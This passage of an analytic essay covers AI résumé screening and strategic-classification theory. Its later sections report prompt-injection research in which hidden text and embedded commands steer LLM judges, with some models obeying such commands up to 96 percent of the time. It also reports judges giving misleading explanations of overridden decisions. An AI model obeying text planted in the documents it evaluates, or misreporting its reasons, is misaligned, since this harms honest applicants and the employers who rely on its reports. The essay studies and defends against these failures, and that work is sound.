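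Some score changes seem closer to noise than to a consistent preference. When Chen and Xiao changed the presentation of two candidates' résumés in the same way, the result of the comparison changed 28 to 46 percent of the time, depending on which small open model did the scoring. The most accurate model, Llama-3.1-8B, put the stronger candidate first in 78 percent of pairs with a known order, yet its results changed 30 percent of the time. Some of these changes corrected mistakes, so the figures measure instability rather than error.

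Larger models can be inconsistent too, and their answers depend partly on how an employer asks the question. Roy and colleagues gave the same résumés to four open models in several formats. When the models compared two résumés, all four chose the stronger one more often if it came second. Two of them, Nemotron-3-Ultra and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, chose it less than half the time if it came first. This order effect is unfair, but applicants can't easily exploit it because they don't usually control the order. An employer can detect it by running every comparison in both orders.

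Scores also reflected qualifications better than yes-or-no answers did for résumés other than the backend engineer's. After the researchers removed evidence of three required qualifications, every model's average score fell in at least 13 of the 14 jobs, but each model shortlisted the résumé less often in only 2 to 12 of the jobs, depending on the model. An employer that asks only for a yes or no therefore loses information that a score from the same model would have provided.

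Checklists had a different weakness, which was that models detected missing qualifications less reliably than present ones. When Roy and colleagues asked whether a résumé showed particular qualifications, all four models reliably detected the ones the researchers had added. DeepSeek-V4-Pro detected 87 percent of the missing ones, but MiniMax-M3 detected only 26 percent. With a judge like MiniMax-M3, an applicant who lacks a required skill may not need to invent it, because the judge often misses the omission.

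### Hidden text in real résumés

Some applicants add text to their résumé files that a person looking at the page doesn't see but a program extracts along with everything else. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, searched 196,682 résumés from the recruitment software company hireEZ. Their detector flagged 2,030, or about 1 percent.

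More than 90 percent of the flagged résumés hid professional content rather than commands to the judge. The hidden text was most often a list of skills, and sometimes requirements copied from a job advertisement. The researchers call all of this prompt injection, but most of it is the same kind of unchecked claim that applicants make in visible text.

In the dataset with the longer history, the share of résumés with hidden text stayed between 0.6 and 0.8 percent from late 2019 through 2023. It rose to about 1.2 percent in 2024 and fell to 0.67 percent in the second half of 2025, about the same as in 2019, when hidden text was probably aimed at keyword search. In the other dataset, which starts in July 2024, the share fell from around 1.5 percent to 1.0 percent by late 2025, although the number of such résumés kept growing because more people applied.

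The 1 percent figure is less certain than the size of the dataset suggests. Zhang and colleagues estimate from manual checks that 86.1 percent of the detector's flags are correct, so the 2,030 flags correspond to about 1,750 real cases, or 0.9 percent. They describe their figure as a lower bound because the detector may miss some cases. They inspected 100 résumés that two detectors had cleared and found no hidden text, but that result is compatible with hidden text in up to about 3 percent of cleared résumés, several times the share they measured.

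The study also didn't test whether the hidden text worked, because the résumés came without hiring outcomes and the researchers chose not to experiment on live systems. When Roy and colleagues added three preferred qualifications to the visible text of their résumés, three of the four models gave higher average scores for all 14 jobs, and the fourth did so for 9. Hidden and visible credentials look the same in extracted text, so hidden ones probably also raise scores when the judge receives only that text.

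### One applicant in ten, or eight in ten

*Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models* (Baxi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when several applicants try to steer the same judge. Two models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-4o-mini, ranked ten invented candidates for an IT support job. Some résumés contained an extra sentence that added no qualifications but either praised the candidate or told the judge how to decide.

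When only one of ten equally qualified candidates added a sentence of praise or a command, that candidate rose about four places with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the judge, for either kind of sentence. With GPT-4o-mini, the candidate rose 0.6 places with praise and 2.4 with a command. The gains shrank as more candidates added the sentence, and with DeepSeek-V3.2 they were close to zero once about eight of the ten used it.

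Ranking makes some decline unavoidable, because one candidate can rise only if another falls. Suppose the sentence lifts everyone who uses it above everyone who doesn't, and the order is otherwise random. If k of the ten candidates use it, they take the top k places, with an average rank of (k + 1)/2. Their average rank without the sentence would be 5.5, so each user gains (10 − k)/2 places on average. A single user gains 4.5 places, close to what DeepSeek-V3.2 produced. The average gain drops to 1 place with eight users and to zero with ten.

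These gains are measured against a pool in which nobody uses the sentence, so they don't rule out a gain for late adopters. If eight of the ten applicants use it, the other two rank ninth and tenth, an average of 9.5. If one of those two starts using it, the nine users have an average rank of 5, so the new user expects to rise 4.5 places. In this simplified case, an applicant gains 4.5 places by using the sentence, however many others already do. Everyone will therefore probably use it, and nobody will end up ahead.

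Baxi and colleagues also tested pools of ten candidates, five with ten years of experience and five with five years. They conclude that differences in quality make the tactic less effective on average, but the result for DeepSeek-V3.2 is more worrying. A less experienced candidate who used the command rose by an average of 6.5 places. If the judge otherwise ranks all the more experienced candidates first, the less experienced ones start at an average rank of 8, so the command moves them to between first and second place on average. With GPT-4o-mini the gain was 2.6 places, and praise alone did not help the less experienced candidates.

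If 1 percent of applicants use hidden text independently of each other, about one in ten pools of ten applicants contains a user, and fewer than one in 200 contain two. A user would therefore usually be the only one in the pool, which is when hidden text gives the largest advantage over honest rivals. However, the two studies differ slightly in the behaviour they cover, since most real hidden text lists credentials while the experiment tested praise and commands. The experiment also used a single job description and measured quality only by years of experience, and neither of the models it tested is among today's strongest.

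### Defences at the point of reading

An employer can compare what a person would see on the page with what software extracts from the file. Zhang and colleagues built two detectors that do this. The cheaper one, which produced the 1 percent figure, looks for text that a reader couldn't see and uses a language model to judge whether someone hid it on purpose. It takes 1.35 seconds and costs a hundredth of a cent per résumé. The other uses a model to compare the page images with the extracted text. Its flags are correct more often, 92.7 percent of the time, but it takes 25 seconds, costs 1.3 cents and finds fewer cases overall.

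General-purpose prompt-injection detectors did badly on résumés. In a test with 100 manipulated résumés among 10,000, one detector found five, another found seven, and a third found 87 but also flagged nearly all the honest résumés. Detectors designed to look for commands can easily miss a hidden list of skills, because it reads like any other part of a résumé.

The cheaper detector sometimes flagged decorative text or leftovers from a template, which is a reason not to reject flagged applicants automatically. An employer could instead delete any text a human reader can't see and score the rest, which avoids having to decide who meant to cheat.

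Another defence is to separate the applicant's text from the employer's instructions. Roy and colleagues placed commands inside résumés and varied how they presented the text to the judge. Without protection, three of the four models often followed the commands, at rates up to about 96 percent. The researchers then added a warning that the résumé was evidence, not a source of instructions, and put a marker between its words to identify the text's source throughout. At best, such measures cut compliance to below 6 percent. The warning alone stopped every observed attack on GPT-OSS-120B, but Nemotron-3-Ultra continued to follow commands even with the warning and markers.

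This range of results is a reason to test the particular model an employer plans to use. *ResumeShield* (Barach, 2026) reports that separation alone stopped every attack in a set of 104 synthetic documents, while filtering out suspicious text still let 16.7 percent succeed. But the screener in that test was a simple program that ignored any command inside the marked-off area, so separation was bound to work, which isn't guaranteed with a real language model.

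The judge's explanations can also mislead anyone reviewing its decisions. Roy and colleagues studied 2,191 cases in which a staff member or the applicant tried to reverse the model's ordinary decision. The attempt succeeded in 93 cases, and in all of them the model's account of the candidate or its stated reasons also contained new errors, such as recording a missing qualification as present. A reviewer who reads only the explanation could therefore find a plausible case for the wrong decision, and would have to check the résumé to discover the problem.

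Comparing the visible page with the extracted text can catch hidden credentials, while separating evidence from instructions helps only against commands. Neither stops an applicant from typing a false credential in visible text. But removing hidden text forces the applicant to put the claim where an interviewer can see it and ask about it.

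## Moving the pass mark when applicants adjust to it

A judge that can't stop applicants from inflating their submissions can compensate by setting the pass mark above the standard it is meant to enforce. Computer scientists study this approach under the name strategic classification.

### The judge moves first

Michael Brückner and Tobias Scheffer described an early version of the problem in 2011, with spam filters in mind. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gave it its usual form, a game with two moves. The judge first publishes a rule and commits to it. Each applicant then finds the easiest change to the submission that would turn a rejection into an acceptance, makes it if acceptance is worth more than the effort, and otherwise submits the truth. The judge can predict these responses, so it picks the rule that makes the fewest mistakes about applicants' original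 quality after everyone has responded.

Finding that rule is easy if every possible submission has a price and moving to a more expensive one costs the difference. Hardt and colleagues give the example of a school that learns that children from homes with many books do well. A family that goes from 50 books to 100 pays for 50 books. The best rule is then always a pass mark on the submission's price, because applicants can switch freely between submissions with the same price. To find the mark, the judge takes a sample of people whose quality it knows and assumes that everyone within reach of a given mark will move up to it. It counts the mistakes each possible mark would produce and picks the mark with the fewest.

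This way of modeling the effort and expense of changing a submission is a strong assumption. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) points out that it implies that for any two submissions, at least one can be turned into the other without effort or expense. If one résumé has a patent but no degree and another has a degree but no patent, one of the two applicants could match the other's résumé without any effort or expense. Hardt and colleagues prove that without this assumption, even approximating the best rule is NP-hard.

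### A mark of 80 for a standard of 60

Suppose an employer wants to hire everyone with a quality of 60 or more, and an honest application scores exactly the applicant's quality. Each extra point takes effort equal to one twentieth of what the job is worth to the applicant. Nobody adds more than 20 points, because the effort would exceed the job's value, so the employer sets the pass mark at 80. An applicant with a quality of 59 would need 21 extra points, which take effort equal to 1.05 times the job's value, and doesn't try, while an applicant with a quality of 61 needs only 19, at 0.95 times its value, and gets in.

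Take 100 applicants with qualities spread evenly from 0 to 100. If the mark stays at 60, the 20 applicants between 40 and 60 pass by inflating their evidence, and the employer hires them along with the 40 qualified applicants. If the mark is raised to 80, the employer hires only the 40 qualified applicants.

This improvement burdens the 20 qualified applicants between 60 and 80, who must now inflate applications that were already good enough. An applicant at 70 spends half the value of the job on inflation, which is also the average for the group. Total spending is 10 jobs' worth under either mark, so raising the mark shifts the waste from unqualified applicants to qualified ones without adding to it. An applicant at 70 who refuses to inflate fails, even though one at 65 can pass by inflating.

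The employer also has to stick to its stated pass mark. Unqualified applicants have no reason to climb to 70, so a score of 70 probably comes from someone honest and qualified, and the employer will be tempted to make an exception. But once applicants expect exceptions at 70, everyone from 50 upwards has a reason to climb there.

### When the scale runs out

The example works because the scale leaves room to raise the mark. Suppose a language model makes inflation easier, so that each extra point takes effort worth only a fiftieth of the job. Applicants can then raise their scores by 50 points, and the mark would have to be 110. If the scale stops at 100, even a mark of 100 lets in all ten applicants between 50 and 60.

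*Test Design under Falsification* (Perez-Richet and Skreta, 2022) works out the best test for this situation. That test gives some applicants a chance of acceptance even though their scores show they fall short.

In the example, a score of 100 still guarantees the job, but a score of 55 now gives a 10 percent chance of getting it. Inflating from 55 to 100 would use up 45/50, or 90 percent, of the job's value, so the applicant would gain 10 percent, the same as from reporting 55 honestly. Any score s between 50 and 100 gives a chance of 1 − (100 − s)/50, which is just enough to remove the reason to inflate. The ten applicants between 50 and 60 now lose nothing by telling the truth, and on average one of them gets in instead of all ten.

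Qualified applicants still inflate to 100, and the test depends on it. With these numbers, they do equally well whether or not they inflate, and the model assumes that they do while unqualified applicants don't. The employer can give qualified applicants a definite reason to inflate by lowering the chances of anyone who scores between 60 and 99. Perez-Richet and Skreta prove that every optimal test requires some inflation by qualified applicants, so no truthful rule does as well, as with Kephart's disguised produce.

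The table applies their result to three different costs. It assumes that a hire's value to the employer is their quality minus 60, so a very weak hire does more harm than a borderline one.

| Cost of one point, as a share of the job's value | Score that earns the best chance | Chance for qualified applicants | Chance at quality 55 | Chance at quality 40 | Spending by an applicant at 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
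| 1/20 | 80 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 50% of the job |
| 1/50 | 100 | 100% | 10% | 0% | 60% of the job |
| 1/160 | 100 | 50% | 22% | 13% | 19% of the job |

At the lowest cost, the employer has to turn away half of the qualified applicants. If it guaranteed every qualified applicant a job, it would also have to give nearly everyone else a chance of one, to keep them from inflating their claims. As the cost of inflating falls towards zero, so does everyone's chance of being hired, and at zero the employer rejects everybody.

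Raising the cost of manipulation never hurts the employer in this model, but it can hurt applicants. When the cost of a point rises from 1/80 to 1/40 of the job's value, the 100 applicants' combined gain, net of what they spend, falls from the value of 40 jobs to the value of 20.

An employer that sees a score of 55 will not want to honour the 10 percent chance. Perez-Richet and Skreta solve this by having the test report only "approve" or "reject". Approved applicants are good enough on average, so an employer that can't see their scores has no reason to overrule the test. For an AI judge, this means keeping scores from the hiring manager.

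### What the employer has to know

Raising the pass mark from 60 to 80 assumes that the employer knows how hard it is for applicants to inflate their scores by a point, and that it is equally hard for all of them. It also assumes that applicants know the mark and respond to it sensibly, and that inflating an application doesn't change quality.

If the designer misjudges how far applicants can raise their scores, the pass mark will accept or reject the wrong people. If applicants can raise their scores by only 10 points, a mark of 80 rejects everyone who starts between 60 and 70. If they can raise them by 40, it accepts everyone who starts above 40. And if some applicants can gain 20 points and others only 5, no single mark is right for both groups.

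An employer that doesn't know how hard it is for applicants to adjust to its pass mark can try to learn this. *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (Dong, Roth and colleagues, 2017) studies a judge that sees neither this difficulty nor applicants' true features, and adjusts its rule round by round. The paper compares the judge's losses with those of the best fixed rule in hindsight, allowing for how applicants would have responded to that rule. If the gap shrinks over time and applicants keep coming from the same population, the judge ends up with the rule it would have chosen had it known how hard adjusting was, but new writing tools change the population.

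The rule can also change the costs of adjusting to it. When American colleges made admissions tests optional during the pandemic, demand and prices for test preparation fell, and families spent more on essay coaching and extracurricular activities. *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty* (Alhanouti, Bayraksan and Naghizadeh, 2026) uses this case to motivate a model in which a college picks this year's rule knowing roughly how it will affect next year's costs. In the simulations, a college that plans ahead makes more mistakes in the first year but fewer overall, partly because its first rule makes later gaming harder.

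Applicants who don't know the mark may raise their scores too much or too little, and even those who know it may not respond as the theory predicts. *Beyond Rational Illusion* (Lv, Mao and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways this can go wrong. In "over-defense", the judge raises the mark to counter manipulation that doesn't happen, and rejects qualified people who told the truth. In "under-defense", applicants manipulate more than is worthwhile for them. For example, an applicant at 50 who is desperate enough to spend one and a half times the job's value gets past a mark of 80.

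In the example, whether the employer should raise the mark depends on how many applicants would inflate. Suppose a share q of applicants inflate whenever it is worthwhile, whatever their quality, and the rest never do. A mark of 80 wrongly rejects the 20(1 − q) qualified applicants between 60 and 80 who don't inflate. A mark of 60 wrongly accepts the 20q unqualified applicants between 40 and 60 who do. If both mistakes are equally bad, the employer should raise the mark only if more than half of applicants would inflate, and no mark in between does better than both. Hidden text in résumés is much rarer than that, so an employer that raised its mark to offset it would mostly reject honest people. Polishing with a language model is far more widespread, and more than half of applicants could well do it.

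### What language models advise

Applicants can also ask a language model what to change. Xie, Rauch and Zhang (2025), in *How Strategic Agents Respond*, tested whether its advice resembles the theory's predictions. They simulated 1,000 people in each of five settings: hiring, loans, law school admissions, personal income and public assistance. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 recommended how each person should divide their effort, without seeing the scoring rule.

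The theoretical response and the models' advice often produced similar average results. In hiring, the theoretical response raised scores by 0.273 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.312 for GPT-5's advice, 0.212 for GPT-4o's and 0.160 for GPT-4.1's. The models' advice could raise scores more than the theoretical response because the theoretical applicant stops when the burden of further effort outweighs the gain, while the models sometimes recommended effort beyond that point.

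Loans were the exception. The theoretical response raised scores by 0.095, while the models' advice raised them by 0.010 or less. The theoretical applicant put most of their effort into taking out more real-estate loans, which raised the score without making them more likely to repay. The models mostly recommended sensible things like reducing debt, which barely raised the score under this rule. Someone who could query the rule directly might have found the loophole.

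Xie and colleagues conclude that the theory is a reasonable stand-in for applicants who follow a model's advice. This offers limited reassurance to an employer setting a pass mark, because in their simulations the theory predicts the same change for everyone, whereas the models' advice varied from person to person. An employer that raised its mark by the average increase in scores would still misjudge applicants whose scores rose by more or less than that. The study also had no human participants, and its judge was a simple statistical formula applied to facts such as education and income, not a language model reading text.

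### When effort makes applicants better

Some of the effort that raises a score also raises quality. An applicant who practises SQL for a month to pass a screening test becomes a better engineer, and the employer has no reason to discourage this.

*How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) examines which rules lead people to choose this kind of effort. In its main example, a student has limited hours and is graded on a test and homework. An hour of studying adds 2 points to each. An hour of preparing to cheat adds 3 points to the test alone, and an hour of copying answers adds 3 points to the homework alone. So if only one of the two counted, the student would gain more points per hour by being dishonest than by studying.

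The teacher can still get the student to study by choosing the right weights. If the test counts for a share b of the grade, an hour of studying adds 2 points, an hour of cheating adds 3b, and an hour of copying adds 3(1 − b). Studying is the best choice when b is between one third and two thirds, but if the test counts for the whole grade, the student cheats.

Whether any such weights exist depends on how easily the student can replace studying. Matching an hour of studying takes 40 minutes of cheating plus 40 minutes of copying, or 80 minutes in total. If the total were under an hour, the student could always do better by switching, and no rule that rewards higher scores could prevent it. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that suitable weights exist whenever the total is at least an hour, so if any rule that rewards higher scores can induce the desired effort, a weighted sum can too. This holds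 even when effort has diminishing returns, although they affect which weights work.

The same arithmetic applies to hiring when applicants can use a language model to write their applications. Suppose an employer scores a written application and an interview, and an hour of learning the job adds 2 points to each. An hour of memorising stock answers adds 3 points to the interview, and an hour of using a language model adds 10 points to the application. Applicants can then match an hour of learning with 12 minutes of using the model and 40 minutes of memorising, or 52 minutes in total, so no weighting of the two scores makes them choose learning. The employer would have to redesign the interview so that an hour of memorising adds no more than 2.5 points.

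Kleinberg and Raghavan assume that people always want a higher score and understand how their effort affects it. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) extends the analysis to pass-or-fail decisions, where applicants aim only for a good chance of passing. It also covers applicants who misunderstand the rule or the effects of their effort.

The employer also has to know which kinds of effort improve quality, and this is often unclear. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) gives the example of a software company that favours applicants who contribute to open-source projects. The rule encourages improvement if contributing makes people better engineers. But if good engineers just tend to contribute more, applicants who start contributing to get the job don't become more skilled. Past data can look the same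 in both cases. The paper defines improvement as the change in people's average quality caused by their response to the rule, and gaming as a response that brings no such gain.

They prove that any method that could reliably find rules that lead applicants to improve could also work out the direction of cause and effect between the features involved. Data on past applicants generally isn't enough to determine that, but an experiment might be. The company could give randomly chosen new hires time for open-source work and check whether their skills improve more than their colleagues'.

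Dropping every feature that doesn't itself cause quality isn't enough. A coding test score doesn't make anyone a better programmer, but the test still encourages improvement if learning to program is the easiest way to raise the score. In another example from Miller and colleagues, a rule based only on such a score leads people to improve because raising skill and score together takes less effort than raising the score alone.

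### Passing one stage at a time

Many employers screen in stages, with a résumé filter first and then a test or an interview. This can make manipulation easier, because an applicant who has passed a stage no longer has to meet its requirements. Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues (2023), in *Sequential Strategic Screening*, call the tactic of adjusting to each stage in turn a zig-zag.

The paper's numerical example could describe an employer that worries about overqualified applicants. Let x be how senior an applicant appears and y how keen they appear on hands-on work, both starting at zero. The first stage requires 4y − 3x to be at least 1, so keenness has to outweigh seniority. The second requires x to be at least 1. The effort a change takes equals the straight-line distance the applicant moves.

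To meet both requirements at once, the applicant must move to x = 1 and y = 1, which costs √2, or about 1.41. In stages, the applicant can raise y to 0.25 to pass the first test, at a cost of 0.25, and then raise x to 1 to pass the second, at a cost of 1. The total is 1.25, so an applicant who values the job at 1.3 would get in if the employer applied the tests in stages, but wouldn't try if it applied them together. After the second stage, 4y − 3x is −2, far below the first stage's requirement.

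Cohen and colleagues prove that applicants can save an arbitrarily large amount of effort by going through the stages in turn. In one family of examples, this takes at most 3 units of effort, while the effort of meeting both requirements together can grow without limit. Their model also counts every change between stages as effort, so an applicant who has a language model write a fresh version for each stage might need even less.

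Zig-zagging saves applicants no effort if no stage penalises them for having more of something. An employer that wants such penalties can score the complete file again at the end, against all the requirements. Cohen and colleagues propose raising the mark at every stage by the full amount by which applicants can raise their scores. Under their assumptions, this accepts as many qualified applicants as possible without accepting any unqualified ones. With these higher marks, testing in stages accepts at least as many qualified applicants as testing everything at once, because they can also zig-zag to save effort.

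Stages can also encourage improvement when the same people come back repeatedly. In a single round, people who only need to reach a mark will fake a skill whenever that takes less effort than learning it. But they have to fake it again in every round, whereas a skill they have learned mostly lasts. Suppose a point of skill takes 3 units of effort to learn and 1 to fake, and a tenth of it fades between rounds. Learning the point takes 3 units in the first round, and keeping it up takes 0.3 in each later one. Over three rounds, faking still takes less effort than learning, at 3 units against 3.6, but over four it takes more, at 4 against 3.9.

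*Sequential Strategic Classification with Multi-Stage Selective Classifiers* (Huang, Alkarmi and Liu, 2026) models this effect. People move up or down a ladder of tests, or stay where they are when a result is unclear, and higher levels bring larger rewards. If each test is only slightly harder than the last, people who never game can do better in the long run than people who never improve, even though gaming takes less effort per point. If the tests are badly spaced, people who game do better, and completely unqualified people reach very high levels. The model suits promotions and renewable grants better than a single job application, where the applicant may never face the same judge again.

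## How much weight to give what applicants control

When some applicants can inflate their scores much more than others, no pass mark separates good applicants from those who are just good at inflating their scores, but the judge can still decide how much weight to give the submission.

### Two abilities in one score

A high score can come from quality or from gaming ability, and a reader who sees only the score can't tell which. *Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) shows that when higher stakes give people more reason to raise their scores, the scores reveal more about gaming ability and less about what people would have done if nobody were judging.

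Suppose quality and gaming ability are independent and have equal variance, and each applicant inflates their score by half their gaming ability. Gaming then accounts for 20 percent of the variance in scores. If the prize triples in value and applicants inflate three times as much, gaming accounts for 69 percent.

Extra readers can therefore do harm. If one employer has learned a lot from applicants' online portfolios and others start reading them too, applicants have more reason to polish them, and the first employer learns less.

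None of this happens if everyone games equally well, because the judge can subtract the same amount from every score.

### The best weight in a small model

*Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) works out how much a judge should rely on a score that applicants can influence. The judge estimates each applicant's quality from a score x as bx plus a constant, so each extra point raises the estimate by b. Applicants want the highest estimate possible because it determines something like the size of a grant or a place in a ranking.

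Inflating a score by d points costs an applicant d²/(2g), where g is gaming ability. The applicant keeps inflating until the next point costs as much as it brings, which happens at d = bg. The score is therefore

x = q + bg

where q is quality. The more the judge relies on the score, the more applicants inflate it.

Let quality have a variance of 1 and gaming ability a variance of k², and let the two be independent. The constant corrects for average inflation, so only differences between applicants cause errors. The judge's average squared error is

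(1 − b)² + b⁴k²

The first term is the loss from giving too little weight to real differences in quality. The second is the noise from gaming. It contains the fourth power of the weight b because the weight first makes applicants inflate and then multiplies the inflation. A judge that ignores submissions has b = 0 and an error of 1.

The error is smallest where 2k²b³ + b = 1. For k = 1 that gives a weight of about 0.59.

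A judge that doesn't commit to a weight in advance ends up with a different one. It fits the weight that best predicts quality from the scores applicants have sent, which is 1/(1 + b²k²), where b is the weight applicants were responding to. The fitted weight is stable only if it equals b, so k²b³ + b = 1. For k = 1, b is about 0.68.

| Spread of gaming ability (k) | Best committed weight | Stable fitted weight | Best weight once committed judge has the scores | Error, committed | Error, fitted |
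|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.77 | 0.80 |

Using a weight of 0.68 instead of 0.59 can change which applicant comes first. For example, suppose quality and gaming ability are measured in points, each with a standard deviation of 10. One applicant has a quality of 70 and a gaming ability of 10, and another has 60 and 25. At a weight of 0.68, they score 76.8 and 77.1, so the weaker applicant wins. At 0.59, they score 75.9 and 74.8, so the stronger applicant wins.

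Commitment lowers the weight because a lower weight makes applicants inflate less, which makes the scores more informative. At 0.68 the judge is already making the best use of the scores it has, so a slightly lower weight does almost no harm. If the judge made the best possible use of the scores at each weight, its error would fall from 0.32 at 0.68 to 0.26 at 0.59. At 0.59 it underuses the better scores, which adds 0.03, so its actual error is 0.29.

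The judge is tempted to cheat because of that last 0.03. Once applicants have written their submissions expecting a weight of 0.59, the judge would do better to switch to 0.74. But if applicants expect the switch, they inflate more and the advantage disappears.

An employer using an AI judge may be tempted to refit the weight after every round, as ordinary maintenance, using that round's scores and the quality they turned out to reflect. The weight then settles at 0.68 when k = 1, but ends up alternating between about 0.87 and 0.13 when k = 3. In the high-weight rounds, the error is more than five times what it would be if the employer ignored submissions. A judge calibrated once, on applications from before anyone gamed it, uses a weight of 1. Its error is then k², which is the same as if it ignored submissions when k = 1 and nine times as large when k = 3.

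Commitment also requires some market power. Frankel and Kartik point out that one college among many can't reduce test preparation by giving test scores less weight. It would only make worse use of the scores than its rivals do. They suggest that government intervention or collusion among colleges might bring the weight down. A large platform, or an employer whose applicants tailor their submissions to it, is better placed to act alone.

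### Several pieces of evidence

Most judges see more than one score. *Scoring Strategic Agents* (Ball, 2025) extends the model to several features and lets an applicant's ability to game them differ from one feature to the next. It also adds an intermediary that combines the features into a single score for a separate decision maker, as an AI judge does when it passes a total to a hiring manager.

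Suppose the features are a supervised test and a cover letter. If nobody gamed them, each would measure quality with an error as large as the variation in quality, and each would get a weight of one third. But applicants differ in their ability to game them, with a standard deviation of 1 for the test and 2 for the letter. Solving Ball's equations gives the following weights.

| Arrangement | Weight on test | Weight on letter | Error |
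|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody games | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Manager sees both features and can't commit | 0.338 | 0.285 | 0.377 |
| Manager sees only a committed score | 0.350 | 0.273 | 0.376 |
| Manager commits to the decision itself | 0.332 | 0.262 | 0.375 |

The committed score underweights the letter, to discourage inflation, and overweights the test. If the manager could see the two separately, she would put a weight of about 0.335 on the test and 0.289 on the letter. She can't apply these weights because she sees only the total.

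The designer gives the test more weight than it deserves so that the manager has no reason to adjust the score. If the designer only cut the weight on the letter, the scores would understate the differences between applicants, and the manager would learn to scale them back up. The extra weight on the test keeps the score right on average. A manager who commits to the decision itself doesn't need this correction. Ball proves that every weight is then lower than in the committed score, provided the features' errors are unrelated.

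Under the same condition, he works out which features should get more weight than the manager would choose after seeing everything. This depends on a ratio for each feature, which is the cube of the standard deviation of its error when nobody games it, divided by the standard deviation of gaming ability. The higher the ratio, the higher the feature's weight should be relative to the manager's after-the-fact choice. So a rough measure that everyone games about equally gets more than its after-the-fact weight, while a precise measure that only some people can game gets less, though it may still have the larger weight of the two.

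Commitment hardly improves accuracy in this example. Each feature has a weight of only about a third, so applicants don't inflate either very much to begin with.

### When gaming ability spreads out

These results cover rules that add up weighted scores. Qian and Yu prove that more elaborate rules also eventually fail, including those that offer applicants a menu of reports with different chances of acceptance.

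In Qian and Yu's model, applicants report their latent quality (what the record doesn't show). Inflating the report by d points costs c(d/θ), where θ is the applicant's gaming ability and a job is worth 1. The employer hires a fixed share of applicants and can commit to any rule. Qian and Yu judge a rule by the value of the people hired minus what applicants spend on inflation.

They defend their assumption that gaming ability is unrelated to latent quality by arguing that, among surgeons with similar experience, skill at polishing a résumé with AI need not reflect skill at surgery.

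Under that assumption, as gaming ability varies more among people with the same record, the most that any rule can gain from reports shrinks to zero. Any rule close to the social optimum then hires almost exactly the people with the best records. Qian and Yu call this strategic feature collapse.

The proof compares two applicants with the same record. Let c square its input. The stronger applicant has a latent quality of 60 and a gaming ability of 50, and the weaker one has 40 and 150. A report of 70 costs the stronger applicant (10/50)² = 0.04 and the weaker one (30/150)² = 0.04, or 4 percent of the job's value each. The weaker applicant can therefore copy any report up to 70 for at most that much. Above 70, each further point costs the weaker applicant less, so if going higher is worthwhile for the stronger applicant, it is worthwhile for the weaker one too. No rule can therefore make the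 stronger applicant's chance of acceptance more than 4 percentage points higher than the weaker one's.

If the gap in gaming ability were 1,000 instead of 100, the limit would be 0.04 percentage points. The stronger applicant can still win easily when they are also the better gamer. But if gaming ability ranges widely enough, most strong applicants have many weaker rivals who are much better gamers and do almost as well. Strong and weak applicants then have nearly the same average chance across the whole range.

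It matters whether AI makes all applicants better at gaming or widens the differences between them. With the same cost function, an applicant with gaming ability θ will inflate a report by up to θ points to get a job. If AI gives everyone a gaming ability between 100 and 101, the employer can require a report of 160. Everyone with a latent quality of 60 or more can reach it, and nobody below 59 can.

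Now suppose gaming ability is spread evenly from 1 to 201. The same requirement admits 50.5 percent of applicants with a latent quality of 60 and 30.5 percent of those with a latent quality of 20. If the range is ten times as wide and the employer raises the requirement to 1,060, it admits about 50 percent of the first group and 48 percent of the second.

The harmless case depends on reports having no upper limit, but a real application can't score above the maximum. Frankel and Kartik show that the judge should again lower the weight in a simple version of their model with a maximum score.

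The evidence doesn't establish whether AI is making applicants more or less equal in their ability to game the evaluation. The writing tool that Cui and colleagues studied narrowed the gap in tailoring between workers, but proposals on the same site varied more after ChatGPT's release than before it. Neither finding is a direct measure of gaming ability, because tailoring also depends on how hard a worker tries.

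### A second way in

Before the limit, reports keep some value, and a fairly simple rule captures nearly all of it. Qian and Yu call it dual-track screening. Applicants with strong records get in directly, without a report. Some applicants the employer would otherwise reject can submit a report, and they get in if it meets a demanding requirement that depends on their record. The employer raises the bar for direct entry slightly to make room for them.

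The second track works because even the applicants who are best at gaming the system will only go so far. A requirement can be set just beyond what a mediocre applicant with that skill would reach. An excellent applicant can still meet it, but only if they are also among the best at gaming.

In one of their examples, the record p and latent quality x are unrelated numbers between 0 and 1. A hire is worth p + 4x, so latent quality, which the employer can't see, matters more than the record. The employer can hire half the applicants. Among those with p below 0.5, gaming ability lies between s and 2s, and the best rule requires a report of 2s + 0.75 − p/2.

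For p = 0.4 and s = 10, the requirement is 20.55. No one will inflate by more than 20, so meeting the requirement isn't worthwhile for anyone with a latent quality below 0.55. Applicants with the highest possible latent quality need a gaming ability of at least 19.55, which only 4.5 percent of them have. The other 95.5 percent stay out, even though their latent quality is just as high.

The gain over hiring on records alone is roughly D/s, where s is the spread and D depends on the setting, so doubling the spread halves the gain. As s grows, the most that any other rule could add to this gain becomes negligible next to 1/s. In the example, D is 5/512. At s = 10, the second track fills fewer than one in a hundred places and adds about 0.001 to a total value of 1.375, whereas knowing everyone's latent quality would add 0.385.

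The 1/s rule requires extra conditions, including limits on how tightly gaming ability can cluster. Without them, the value of reports can shrink far more slowly. If gaming ability has no upper limit in any group, D is zero and the second track offers no benefit at this scale. Results are better when the spread in gaming ability is modest. In a numerical example where the best gamers can inflate their reports twice as far as the worst, the best rule still recovers part of the selection on latent quality.

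### What useless reports cost applicants

An employer may still require reports after it stops learning from them. Applicants do the work of writing them, so the employer has no reason to drop the requirement if it would pick the same people either way.

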